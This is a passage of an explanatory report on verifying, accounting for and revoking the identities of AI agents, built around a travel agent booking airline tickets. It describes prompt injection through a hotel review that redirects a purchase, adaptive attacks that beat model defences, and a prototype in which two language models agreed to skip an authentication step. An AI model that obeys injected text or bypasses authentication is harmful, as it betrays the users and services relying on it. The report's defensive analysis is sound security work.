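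### A changed model or prompt under the same key

Code signing partly solves the problem of an operator changing its agent but keeping the key. The travel company could sign hashes of the model's weights, the instructions and the list of tools, so that any change to them would show. But the company probably rents its model from an AI developer, which may not reveal the weights or may update them without notice. Hashes also omit much of what determines an agent's behaviour, including its memory of earlier conversations and the web pages it has just read.

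Otsuka and colleagues note that even an unchanged model can produce different outputs from the same input, partly because most systems choose each word with some randomness. They conclude that no check at a single moment can fully verify an agent. Ordinary programs can be unpredictable too, but the publisher's earlier tests of a signed program at least apply to the same code. With an agent, a small change in the wording of a request can make it act differently.

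A hash is still useful after an incident. It can show that the travel company changed the instructions the day before the agent bought 300 tickets by mistake.

### Hostile text and valid signatures

Prompt injection lets an attacker hijack the booking agent without stealing its key. For example, a hotel review might contain hidden instructions to buy a different ticket, and an agent that obeyed them would sign the purchase as usual. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues, as Flanagan does, that a service can't decide whether to grant access from the caller's identity alone.

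A similar problem affected signed software in 2020, when attackers broke into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and inserted malicious code into an update before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The attackers didn't steal the signing key, and the signature was genuine, but SolarWinds had signed code it didn't intend to. That attack took months of work inside SolarWinds' systems, whereas writing a hotel review to mislead an agent takes a few minutes.

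The car system is designed to handle senders that have valid certificates but send false messages. A car with a broken position sensor would sign the wrong location, and its neighbours would report it. Services could report hijacked agents in the same way, but would find them harder to recognise. If two cars claim to occupy the same space, one of the messages must be false, but a service can't tell from a request for a ticket to Porto whether the customer wanted it. The right response is also less clear. A broken sensor stays broken until someone repairs it, but the booking agent may work perfectly on its next request, and blocking it would cut off the travel company's other customers.

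Training models to ignore hostile instructions reduces the risk, but few security specialists would rely on it. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the organisations that advised NIST broadly agreed that injected instructions were the greatest threat to agents. One filing cited attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but an attacker can try thousands of times.

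### Binding keys to hardware

Otsuka and colleagues argue that only hardware can guarantee that an agent is unique. Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that won't release its private keys, so a copy of the agent on another computer can't use them to prove its identity. Code-signing rules now rely on hardware too, because keys were stolen. Since June 2023, certificate authorities have had to require publishers to keep their private keys in secure hardware.

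The protection depends on sound hardware. The software flaw behind Estonia's crisis also affected TPMs in Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu computers, and the Estonian Information System Authority estimated the total at a billion chips or more. In Estonia's second fault, a manufacturer generated keys outside the chip, which the cardholder couldn't detect. A service that relies on hardware binding therefore trusts the manufacturer as well as the operator.

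Hardware also identifies a machine more readily than the agents running on it. Ten copies of the booking agent on one server could all use the same TPM. Cloud companies also routinely move programs between servers, which causes problems if a program's key can't move with it. Some processors can sign a hash of the program they have loaded (*remote attestation*). This would let the airline check that the travel company is running the software it declared, if the company controls the model or rents it from a developer that supports remote attestation. It wouldn't show whether the software has just read malicious instructions in a hotel review.

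Booth and colleagues ask whether agent identities should be tied to specific hardware and how anyone would enforce that. For the airline, the answer may depend on the amount at stake. Requiring a hardware key makes sense for a company with €20,000 of monthly credit, because misuse of a copied key would be expensive. For a single prepaid ticket, the requirement would exclude many honest operators and prevent little harm.

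### The model must not decide its own access

If hostile text can redirect a model, the model shouldn't decide what it is allowed to do. The TU Berlin prototype broke this rule by letting language models run the authentication procedure, and two of them agreed to skip a step. In filings to NIST, several organizations, including Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, called for at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model.

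*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a test that assumes an attacker controls everything the model writes. A system passes if the hijacked agent can't exceed its delegated permissions, a thief can't use its credentials elsewhere, and the records show who authorised each action. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells software for enforcing such rules.

They applied the test to four common tools for building agents:

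| Tool | How they examined it | Protection by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it, with a script in place of the model | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code | None |
| Model Context Protocol | Read the specification | Partial |

In the first three tools, a hijacked agent could call any tool that the developer had connected. The Model Context Protocol limits each access token to one server, and that server checks the token without input from the agent's model. But the protocol doesn't require permissions to shrink when one agent delegates to another. None of the first three tools is presented as a way to control access, so the result shows how much they leave to developers rather than a defect in their code.

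Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a *broker*, about 160 lines of ordinary code that sits between agents and their tools:

1. It records the user's permission in a signed token.
2. When an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a new token with narrower permissions and a short lifetime, tied to the identity of the sub-agent's running process.
3. Each time an agent calls a tool, the broker checks the token's signature, holder and limits, and whether anyone has revoked it. It never consults the model.
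4. It adds the action and its delegation chain to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, far less time than a model needs to respond.

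The comparison exaggerates the broker's advantage because the unprotected system had no limits by design. More importantly, under the broker, adding tools didn't increase what a hijacked sub-agent could do, since its reach depended only on its task.

One further attack succeeded, as the researchers expected, because an attacker who could pass as the victim's process could also use its stolen token. The broker therefore needs a reliable way to identify running programs, and hardware can help. In September 2026, Nvidia combined software controls on what agents may do with optional hardware monitoring in its Open Agent Safety Platform, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*.

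The airline can't tell whether the travel company uses a broker, but it can apply the same rule on its own servers by having its booking software check each purchase against Alice's signed permission. Text in a hotel review can't change that software. A hijacked agent could still buy her a €399 ticket to Lisbon for the wrong week, unless the permission also specifies the dates.

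## Whether an identity can hold anyone to account

If a hijacked booking agent buys Alice a ticket for the wrong week, then Alice, the travel company or the airline has to bear the loss. Supporters of certificate authorities (CAs) and trust registries want an issuer to vouch for the travel company, so that the airline can find it and claim the money. Supporters of self-issued identity reply that the airline can refuse to deal with that key again, and that most operators will behave well to protect a good record. Which side is right depends largely on what happens when a caller discards its key and returns with a new one.

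### Telling one customer from a thousand

The standard argument for an issuer comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper distinguishes an *entity*, such as a company, from an *identity*, which the entity presents to others. Its model favours honest parties by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can flood the network, and everyone can use public-key cryptography. An identity can be the hash of a public key, so nobody can forge one. The only remaining problem is that an airline that has never met its callers can't tell whether two keys belong to two companies or to one.

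Without a trusted agency, the airline could set each caller a task that uses up scarce resources. For example, it could send a random number *y* and ask for two values, *x* and *z*, such that the hash of all three ends in *n* zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but the airline can check the answer with a single hash. It could also let accepted customers vouch for new ones. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

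1. A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest customer can pass as ρ customers. If a small agency's laptop can solve the puzzle, an attacker with a thousand such laptops can pose as a thousand agencies.
2. If the airline doesn't test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another on the same machine and create any number of identities.
3. If *q* accepted customers are enough to vouch for a newcomer, *q* dishonest ones can admit any number of false identities.
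4. If *C* honest parties accept newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one weak machine can get ⌊C/q⌋ identities accepted. With 1,000 honest parties and three vouchers per newcomer, that is 333.

The airline could do without an authority only if all parties had nearly equal resources, everyone tested all identities at once, and the number of parties required to vouch for an identity exceeded the number of dishonest or faulty parties. No public booking service could meet these conditions. The first condition is even less realistic now that anyone can rent a thousand cloud machines for an hour.

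Douceur's result shows that the airline needs an authority to count its customers, but it doesn't always need to count them. If a thousand keys each buy a prepaid ticket, the airline has sold a thousand tickets, whoever holds the keys. The count matters when the airline gives each customer something valuable, such as a free seat hold, or relies on customers' ratings.

Douceur's result also does not show that an authority would count entities correctly. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each entity gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check manually or in person, which is expensive.

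### What free identities cost honest newcomers

An airline that can't count its customers can still treat strangers with caution. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the losses this caution causes. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but a player can freely discard an identifier and return as a newcomer.

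If players can't change identifiers, they can all cooperate, because everyone can punish a cheat in the next round. If identifiers are free, the cheat escapes by returning under a new name. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in nearly every round, so cooperation would collapse. Cooperation does survive if established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it because they will benefit from being established later.

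Friedman and Resnick proved that, when mistakes are rare and the population is large, no stable arrangement gives players noticeably more per round, on average, than

1 − α/(2 − α)

Full cooperation would give each player a payoff of 1 per round. If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the loss is about 5%. If they stay for five, the loss is 11%. Over their whole stay, players each lose roughly half the value of one honest exchange, which matters most to those who stay briefly.

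Supporters of self-issued identity could reasonably accept that drawback, but it is greater in practice than in the model, which assumes that every player has a complete and accurate history of every identifier. The airline sees only its own dealings with the travel company, and the shared ratings on ERC-8004 are too easy to fake to supply the rest. Many operators will therefore have to start again as distrusted newcomers at each new service. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an eBay seller who waits for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. The airline similarly makes a new agent pay at once and won't let it hold a seat.

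They also proposed a way to avoid the dues without revealing anyone's name. A trusted intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for each field of activity, such as air travel:

1. The person's software generates a new key pair and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. It signs the request with a key that is already tied to the person's real identity.
3. The intermediary confirms that this person has no pseudonym for air travel yet, and signs the disguised key without learning what it is.
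4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the new public key.

The airline can then permanently exclude a cheat, although neither it nor the intermediary knows who the cheat is. An issuer can therefore make reputations last by limiting each person to one identity, without revealing to anyone who that person is. But the airline couldn't find the cheat to recover its money. The scheme also works poorly for companies, because one person can register several.

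### A $200 fraud

Suppose a dishonest operator can cheat the airline out of $200, and the airline catches half of such frauds. The operator keeps the $200 either way, but loses whatever it has put at risk when the airline catches it. If that loss is *L*, cheating is unprofitable when

½ × L > $200

so *L* must exceed $400. More generally, the loss must exceed *g/p*, where *g* is the gain and *p* is the chance that the airline catches the fraud.

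| What the operator puts at risk | Expected loss per fraud | Expected result of one fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A free key | $0 | Gains $200 |
| A $10 domain name | $5 | Gains $195 |
| A $400 bond | $200 | Breaks even |
| A $500 bond | $250 | Loses $50 |

Better detection doesn't help when keys are free, because even if the airline caught every fraud, the operator would keep the $200 and generate another key. If the airline could also recover the $200 from everyone it caught, a bond of just over $200 would be enough.

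The bond has to cover all the fraud the agent can commit before the airline reacts. If ten copies of the agent each commit a $200 fraud at the same moment, the operator gains $2,000, and the airline will almost certainly catch at least one of them. The bond would then have to exceed about $2,000. Software can easily make ten bookings in the same second, which a human fraudster would struggle to do.

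### Moltbook and the missing issuer

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, vote and build up reputation scores, attracted wide attention in late January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that its researchers found the site's database open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

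These figures don't prove anyone cheated, since people may have good reasons to run many agents. The 17,000 owners were also accounts, so the number of people may have been smaller. Only the owner records showed that the 1.5 million agents represented far fewer independent participants. The database also exposed every agent's login token. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains, an attacker with a token could act as that agent, so even an accurate list of owners wouldn't show who had written a given post.

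*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, cites Moltbook as evidence that people fabricate agent identities. To stop agents from praising themselves under other names, the report proposes tying every agent to a verified person who is accountable for it and giving each person at most one root credential. A rating system could then disregard praise that all comes from the same source.

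However, Reid and colleagues doubt that anyone is in a position to issue such credentials on the open internet. Someone has the authority to issue them within a company, or on a platform whose members have agreed to common rules, but perhaps nobody has the standing to issue identities to agents across so many jurisdictions. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no incentive to identify anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. The technical standards are mature, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials, and no single party with the standing or funding to create one.

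Let's Encrypt, which has been called the closest precedent for issuing credentials to AI agents, only checks control of a domain. Software can do that at almost no cost, but an issuer that had to establish who is accountable for each agent would need slower and more expensive checks.

### Real companies with misleading names

Even a careful check of a company's legal identity can produce a misleading result. CAs charge more for *extended-validation* certificates because they confirm that the applicant is a legally registered organisation. Browsers used to display the organisation's name next to the web address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky, unrelated to the well-known payments company Stripe, which is incorporated in Delaware. He then obtained an extended-validation certificate for his company. The certificate was accurate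 because the company was real, but Apple's Safari browser showed visitors the name "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address. The registration cost $100 and the certificate $77, and the whole process took him less than an hour.

In 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the organisation's name out of the address bar. Google's researchers had found that users hardly noticed whether it was there.

The airline's software could check a company more thoroughly than Safari's users could, because it could compare the registration number as well as the name. But this only helps if the airline already knows which number to expect. With a first-time customer, the check would show only that the company exists. A shell company that cost $100 to register would pass, and the risk of losing it wouldn't deter a $200 fraud unless the airline could also pursue the people behind it.

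### Signed robocalls

The US telephone network provides a much larger test of vouching. Chan and colleagues suggest labelling an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of whoever controls it, to make people accountable for scams. American phone companies already sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, though the signature vouches for less than that. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, explains the process in a proposal for new rules. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), it works like this:

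1. A phone company gets a token from the system's administrator and uses it to obtain a certificate from one of 11 approved CAs.
2. When a customer makes a call, the company signs the caller's number together with a grade of A, B or C. The grade shows how well the company knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number.
3. The company that delivers the call verifies the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call.

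The latest figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells software that blocks robocalls (automated calls, many of them fraudulent), and its data cover calls that reached its customers.

| Grade | What the signing company vouches for | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The customer's identity and right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
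| B | The customer's identity only | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | Neither; the company only passed the call on | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| All calls, signed or unsigned | | 100% | 3.2% |

An A is informative, because calls with one are half as likely as the average call to be robocalls, but it is far from a guarantee. A rough calculation from the table suggests that about one robocall in six has an A. The ten signing companies with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. That share varies widely, from 63.8% in TransNexus' April figures to 98.6% in its July figures.

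One likely reason is that the companies that vouch for callers also earn money from them. ZipDX, a telecoms company, told the FCC that some carriers accept any customer who pays. The offenders are few enough to identify, since ZipDX attributed 80% of the illegal calls it analyzed to 25 carriers.

The system's governing body, the STI-GA, can withdraw phone companies' tokens but rarely does. It told the FCC that it had not permanently withdrawn any on its own initiative, except from companies that failed to pay their fees or report their revenue. The FCC knows of no certification authority that the STI-GA has suspended or removed. To get a token, a phone company needs a company number and certain regulatory filings, but nobody evaluates whether it is a legitimate business.

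In its annual report, the STI-GA (2026) says it responded quickly in 2025 when FCC orders required it to remove providers. It has also told the FCC that some companies corrected their behaviour after complaints. Neither point fully answers the FCC's criticism that the STI-GA seldom removes offenders unless the regulator acts first.

Missing signatures also help explain the system's poor results, though they can't explain the robocalls that arrive with an A grade. Older telephone equipment can't carry signatures, and only 54.8% of the calls in TransNexus's August data arrived with one. TNS (2026), which also sells robocall protection, reports that the largest US carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them in 2025, but that smaller carriers signed only 17.5% of theirs. TransNexus's *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises an FCC consultation in which eight respondents blamed older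 equipment and five blamed undeserved A grades.

Even a correctly assigned A-level attestation doesn't tell the person answering who is calling. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges this and proposes adding verified names.

Issuers of agent credentials could have the same conflict of interest. A platform that hosts the travel company's agent and earns a fee on every booking would have little reason to examine its customer closely. Browser makers can put a careless CA out of business, and an issuer of agent credentials will need to face a similar threat before the airline has much reason to trust its credentials.

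### Bonds and stakes

With a bond, the airline could deal with a customer whose name it doesn't know. But somebody has to decide when the customer forfeits the bond, and an airline that decided this itself could keep an honest customer's money. Friedman and Resnick saw an advantage in entry fees because nobody has to judge the payer's conduct.

But a fee high enough to deter the rich excludes the poor. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average, so a poor player can expect to gain about 10 in total. A wealthy player minds losing money only a hundredth as much. The fee would have to exceed 100 to outweigh the one extra unit a wealthy player gains by cheating, and no poor player would pay that.

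Blockchains can punish some offences automatically. On Ethereum, participants who help confirm transactions lock up a deposit, called a *stake*, and the software destroys part of it if they sign two contradictory statements. Their voting power depends on the size of the stake, so dividing it among a thousand keys gains them nothing, which avoids the problem Douceur identified. But software can detect two contradictory signatures far more easily than it can establish whether Alice asked for Lisbon or Porto.

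Travel agencies already use a similar arrangement, in which a human judges disputes. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, accredits agencies and may require a bank guarantee before they sell tickets on credit. One guarantee can cover many airlines. Without IATA, an agency that dealt with fifty airlines might have to deposit $400 with each, or $20,000 in all. A workable bond therefore again requires a trusted third party, though mainly to hold money and settle disputes.

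Payment in advance is simpler for a single ticket. An operator that has already paid can't gain by disappearing, unless it paid with a stolen card.

### Putting a domain or a company at risk

A good record works much like a bond. If the record attached to travel.example is worth more than $400 in future business to the travel company, a 50% chance of losing it outweighs a $200 gain. The airline can enforce this penalty alone by refusing further bookings.

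Douceur observed that systems which identify computers by domain name rely implicitly on an authority, ICANN, which coordinates those names. He warned that a seemingly unrelated change to such a system can undermine security built on it. The domain name system also does not limit how many names one company may own, so this penalty deters only companies with an established record to lose.

If a credential names the operator rather than the agent, the airline has one company to hold responsible, however many copies of the agent are running. The agent itself has no money to forfeit. Chan and colleagues compare this kind of identity check to the ones ride-hailing companies run on drivers, which reassure passengers who might otherwise stay away. They add that the link between an agent and an identity could serve as evidence that the agent made a contract on someone's behalf, and could point to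 an insurer that has accepted part of the liability.

But an airline will seldom sue over $200. If it catches half the frauds and takes one in ten of those to court, only one fraud in twenty leads to a penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed $4,000 to deter the operator. For small sums, a name is useful mainly because the airline can report it to someone with more power, such as the regulator that licensed the travel company. Requiring a licence would also shut out some honest newcomers.

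The case for naming the operator is much stronger when the possible harm exceeds any bond a small company could afford. If the booking agent leaked thousands of customers' medical details, neither a $400 deposit nor a ruined reputation would compensate those customers. They would need someone to sue, and a self-issued key doesn't identify the operator.

### Evidence that would settle the question

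An airline could test these arguments by randomly requiring new agents to pay in advance, post a bond or show a credential that names their operator, with the same spending limit for all. It could then compare losses per booking and the number of honest newcomers who gave up across the three groups, and measure how much the named operators repaid. It would also need to know how many excluded operators came back, which it could estimate from payment details. If credentials reduced losses no more than bonds did, the airline would have little reason to require an issuer for purchases of that size.

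An answer may come sooner from the telephone network. The FCC has proposed that the STI-GA check phone companies' owners, addresses and past offences before giving them tokens, and permanently remove companies that break the rules. If the FCC adopts the proposal and the share of robocalls among A-grade calls falls well below 1.6%, weak vetting was probably the main problem. If the share hardly changes, it will be hard to argue that any issuer can be relied on to vouch for its paying customers.

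## How quickly a bad credential stops working

An airline may wait months to get its money back from an operator, and in the meantime it has to stop the operator's agent from making more bookings. It also has to stop a thief who has copied an honest travel company's key. Revoking the credential should stop either one, but the airline doesn't learn of the revocation immediately, and the credential keeps working until it does.

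### The exposure window

Suppose a thief copies the booking agent's private key. The exposure window *W* has three parts:

W = D + P + C

- *D* is detection time, from the theft until somebody notices it.
- *P* is publication time, from then until the issuer publishes the revocation.
- *C* is the time for which the airline keeps relying on older information, usually a stored copy of a revocation list. If the credential expires before the airline updates its copy, *C* is the credential's remaining life.

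A thief who can't renew the credential loses access when it expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft. A hijacked agent is harder to stop, because the operator's systems may keep renewing its credential until somebody detects the attack.

An agent that makes *r* requests a second can make *r* × *W* requests during the window. The table compares an agent making ten requests a second with a person making one every 30 seconds, day and night.

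| Window | One way it could arise | Requests by the agent | Requests by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | A five-minute certificate that the thief can't renew | 3,000 | 10 |
| 1 hour | An agent certificate with the default lifetime in Sharif's APKI draft | 36,000 | 120 |
| 1 day | A revocation list that the airline downloads daily | 864,000 | 2,880 |
| 9 days | A list that the airline keeps until the CA's next scheduled update | 7,776,000 | 25,920 |

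If each request returned one customer's record, the agent could copy 36,000 records in an hour, while the person could copy 120. With purchases, the credit may run out before anyone revokes the credential. The travel company's €20,000 of monthly credit buys fifty €400 tickets, which the agent could order in five seconds. No revocation system reacts that fast, so the airline has to rely on spending limits to contain the loss. Revocation matters more for credentials that give access to data or that a thief can use at several services.

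Detection is often the longest part. Li and Feigenbaum observed in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation* (2001) that a thief may hold a key long before anyone discovers the theft, and that no revocation scheme can help during that time. Most of the methods below shorten only *P* or *C*.

### Revocation lists

The oldest method is the *certificate revocation list* (CRL). The CA regularly signs a list of the serial numbers of unexpired certificates it has revoked, which includes the list's issue date and the date of the next list. To check the booking agent's certificate, the airline downloads the list from an address in the certificate, verifies the CA's signature and the date, and looks for the serial number.

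APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) shows part of a Let's Encrypt revocation list from April 2026, with the next update scheduled nine days later. If the airline downloaded this list just before the CA revoked the agent's certificate, it could keep accepting the certificate for nearly nine days while following the rules.

Lists also grow fastest when people need them most. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. Cloudflare replaced its customers' certificates and had the old ones revoked, which increased one CA's list from about 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes. Browsers generally don't download a file that large before opening a web page because it is impractical.

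An airline is in a better position than a browser because it can download each CA's revocation list in the background and use it for thousands of agents. Li and Feigenbaum concluded that such lists work well when a small number of verifiers have fast connections and handle many certificate holders, conditions that closely match the airline's.

### Online status checks

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check one certificate without downloading the whole revocation list. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the CA's server, which returns a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Good" means only that the CA hasn't revoked a certificate with that number. The response may be out of date, because the server usually takes it from the latest list. One response that APNIC reproduces was valid for a week.

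Each check also shows the CA which website someone is visiting and when. In early 2025, Let's Encrypt's servers were answering about 340 billion of these requests a month.

OCSP's worst weakness is that most browsers using it accept a certificate when they get no answer about its status, a policy known as *soft-fail*. An attacker who can intercept the connection can also block the status request. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared soft-fail checking to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome stopped making these checks in 2012.

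A browser could instead refuse the certificate (*hard-fail*), but then if one CA's server failed, many websites would become unreachable, and attackers would have a reason to overload it. Hard-fail is more practical for an airline dealing with agents, because the booking agent can try again a minute later, whereas Alice would probably give up if a page didn't load. The airline might still accept searches when the CA is unreachable, and refuse only purchases on credit.

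In *stapling*, the certificate holder fetches the signed response and presents it with the certificate. This removes the delay and the privacy problem. But a thief can present an old "good" response until it expires, or present no response if the verifier doesn't require one.

Web certificate authorities (CAs) are abandoning online revocation checks, which use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). In 2023 the CA/Browser Forum made OCSP optional for CAs and required them to publish revocation lists. Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service in August 2025.

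### Revocation data sent to browsers

Browser makers can collect the CAs' revocation lists and send the results to every browser. Chrome's version, CRLSets, began as a small selection of urgent cases. Yabing Liu and colleagues, in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), found that it covered only 0.35% of revocations. In their tests of 30 combinations of browser and operating system, many desktop browsers skipped some checks and no mobile browser checked at all. CAs had revoked more than 8% of the unexpired certificates in the study, largely because of Heartbleed, so most users had little protection against many bad certificates.

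CRLite, which Larisch and colleagues proposed in 2017, covers nearly all revocations in a small file. It uses *Bloom filters*, compact tables that never miss a revoked certificate but sometimes flag a valid one by mistake:

1. The browser maker collects all known certificates from the Certificate Transparency logs, and the CAs' lists of revoked ones.
2. It puts the revoked certificates into a first filter.
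3. It tests every valid certificate against this filter and puts those wrongly flagged into a second filter.
4. It corrects the second filter's mistakes with a third, and continues until none remain.

In 2017, CRLite needed 10 megabytes to store the revocation status of about 30 million certificates, plus daily updates averaging 580 kilobytes. The browser looks up each certificate on the user's device, so the lookup doesn't reveal which site the user is visiting, and there is no request for an attacker to block. Firefox has used a version of CRLite by default since 2025.

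The method needs a complete list of certificates, because the browser maker can correct mistakes only for certificates it knows about. Private CAs, which will issue most client certificates for agents, generally don't publish theirs. The Agent Name Service's transparency log could supply such a list, but someone would still have to build the filters and distribute them to airlines.

### What site owners did after Heartbleed

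However well a system distributes revocations, someone has to request them first. Heartbleed was a good test of how quickly site owners do this, because it was front-page news and every affected owner knew to fix the software, get a certificate for a new key, and revoke the old certificate. Liang Zhang and colleagues (2014) studied popular websites and found that, three weeks later, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and over 87% had not been revoked. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found that 14% of the vulnerable sites that replaced their certificates in the first month kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless.

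These delays came from people rather than protocols. Far more sites now renew their certificates automatically, and a company running agents can have its software revoke and replace all their credentials within minutes. But an operator that pastes a long-lived key into a configuration file is about as poorly prepared to replace it quickly as site owners were in 2014.

### Short lifetimes

If a certificate expires soon enough, nobody has to revoke it. The web is slowly moving toward shorter-lived certificates. Until March 2026, CA/Browser Forum rules let new website certificates last up to 398 days. The limit is now 200 days, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt has offered six-day certificates to everyone since January 2026. The Forum's rules let certificate authorities leave revocation information out of certificates that short.

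Short lifetimes are the only method here that works when nobody has noticed the theft, provided the thief who copied the key can't also renew the certificate. But six days is still very long for software. An agent making ten requests a second can send over five million in that time. Agents need lifetimes of minutes, which the issuer can easily manage. For 10,000 running agents with five-minute certificates, it would issue about 33 certificates a second.

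The drawback is that the issuer has to be available all the time. If it is down for ten minutes, all 10,000 agents lose access, including those with nothing wrong. The operator could make credentials last an hour instead, which would outlast most outages but let a thief make up to 36,000 requests. The issuer also has to check more than possession of the old key before renewing a credential, because otherwise a thief who holds the key can keep renewing it.

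### Status lists for verifiable credentials

Issuers of verifiable credentials can use the Bitstring Status List, a W3C standard since 2025. The issuer gives each credential a position in a long row of bits. A 0 means the credential is still good, and a 1 means the issuer has revoked it. The issuer compresses the row and publishes it as a signed credential. To check the travel company's licence, the airline downloads the regulator's list and reads the bit at the licence's position.

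A list has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes before compression and much less afterwards if few bits are 1. The length protects privacy, because the regulator sees that someone downloaded the list but not which licence they were checking. A dishonest issuer could still find out which credential was being checked by giving each one a separate list.

Status lists have the same main weakness as CRLs. The airline's copy may be out of date, and the airline has to decide what to do if it can't get a new one. Status lists can also fill up quickly. If the travel company issued ten single-purchase mandates a second, it would fill a list of minimum size in under four hours. It makes more sense to let mandates expire within minutes and use status lists for long-lived credentials such as the licence.

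### Keys with no issuer

No outside party can declare a self-issued key bad. *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (Rivest, 1998) describes how the holder can use the key to sign a statement that it is no longer safe, then publish that statement. PGP works this way. The holder should prepare the statement in advance and store it separately, in case they lose the key. A thief could also publish such a statement, but this would only end their own access.

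Making sure the airline sees the statement is harder. Rivest proposed a network of bureaus that would collect these statements. Before a transaction, the travel company would get a fresh certificate from its bureau stating that no one had reported its key. This would work, but the airline would again depend on an outside organisation, which supporters of self-issued identity hoped to avoid.

Under Web Bot Auth, the travel company can remove a stolen key from the list on its website. The exposure window depends on how long the airline keeps its copy of that list. The airline can also put the key on its own blocklist, which takes effect as soon as its servers receive the change. That makes *P* and *C* very short at this airline, but a second airline won't know about the block, and the thief can keep using the key there.

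### How recent is recent enough?

Rivest argued more broadly that the verifier should decide how recent revocation information must be, because the verifier bears the loss if it is out of date. A CA that publishes a weekly CRL makes that decision for everyone. He gave the example of an electronic badge reader on the door of a sensitive room, which might require proof from the past day that someone still works for the company. A weekly list can't provide that.

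He therefore proposed that the verifier should decide how recent the evidence must be, and that the certificate holder should supply it. The simplest evidence is a newly issued certificate. If *f* is the last time the issuer confirmed a certificate and *d* is the greatest age that the airline allows, the airline accepts the certificate at time *t* only if

t − f ≤ d

The airline could accept evidence up to a day old for searches, ten minutes old for a prepaid ticket and one minute old for a purchase on credit. If the booking agent's evidence is too old, the airline refuses the request and the agent gets a new certificate. Rivest also suggested that each certificate state a period in which the issuer guarantees it, followed by one in which it is probably still good. A verifier with little at stake could accept the certificate in either period.

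In *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, presented in 2000, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) examined three settings and concluded that CRLs were the most efficient choice in some of them. They also disputed who bears the risk, arguing, by Li and Feigenbaum's account, that online shoppers have limited liability for credit card fraud, while a merchant whose key was stolen could lose its reputation.

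Li and Feigenbaum mostly agreed with Rivest on this point. They argued that the verifier or its insurer usually loses more than the merchant in a single fraud, and that only the verifier can enforce a time limit when it makes its decision. But they rejected his claim that CRLs were wrong in principle, because a verifier can set its own limit and demand a newer list, though not one newer than the latest the CA has published.

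I find no reason in this debate to choose a single method for agents. The airline could use downloaded lists for licences, which change rarely, and require agents to present certificates only minutes old.

### Suspending an agent

A stolen key is only one reason to withdraw an agent's credential. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list others, including the end of a task, a changed model or prompt, corrupted memory, unusual patterns of calls and a detected prompt injection. They recommend four states for an agent's identity:

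| State | What it could mean for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Registered | The travel company has recorded its owner, tools and permissions |
| Active | It can get short-lived credentials and make bookings |
| Suspended | It can't act while the company investigates |
| Retired | It can't act again, but its records remain for later disputes |

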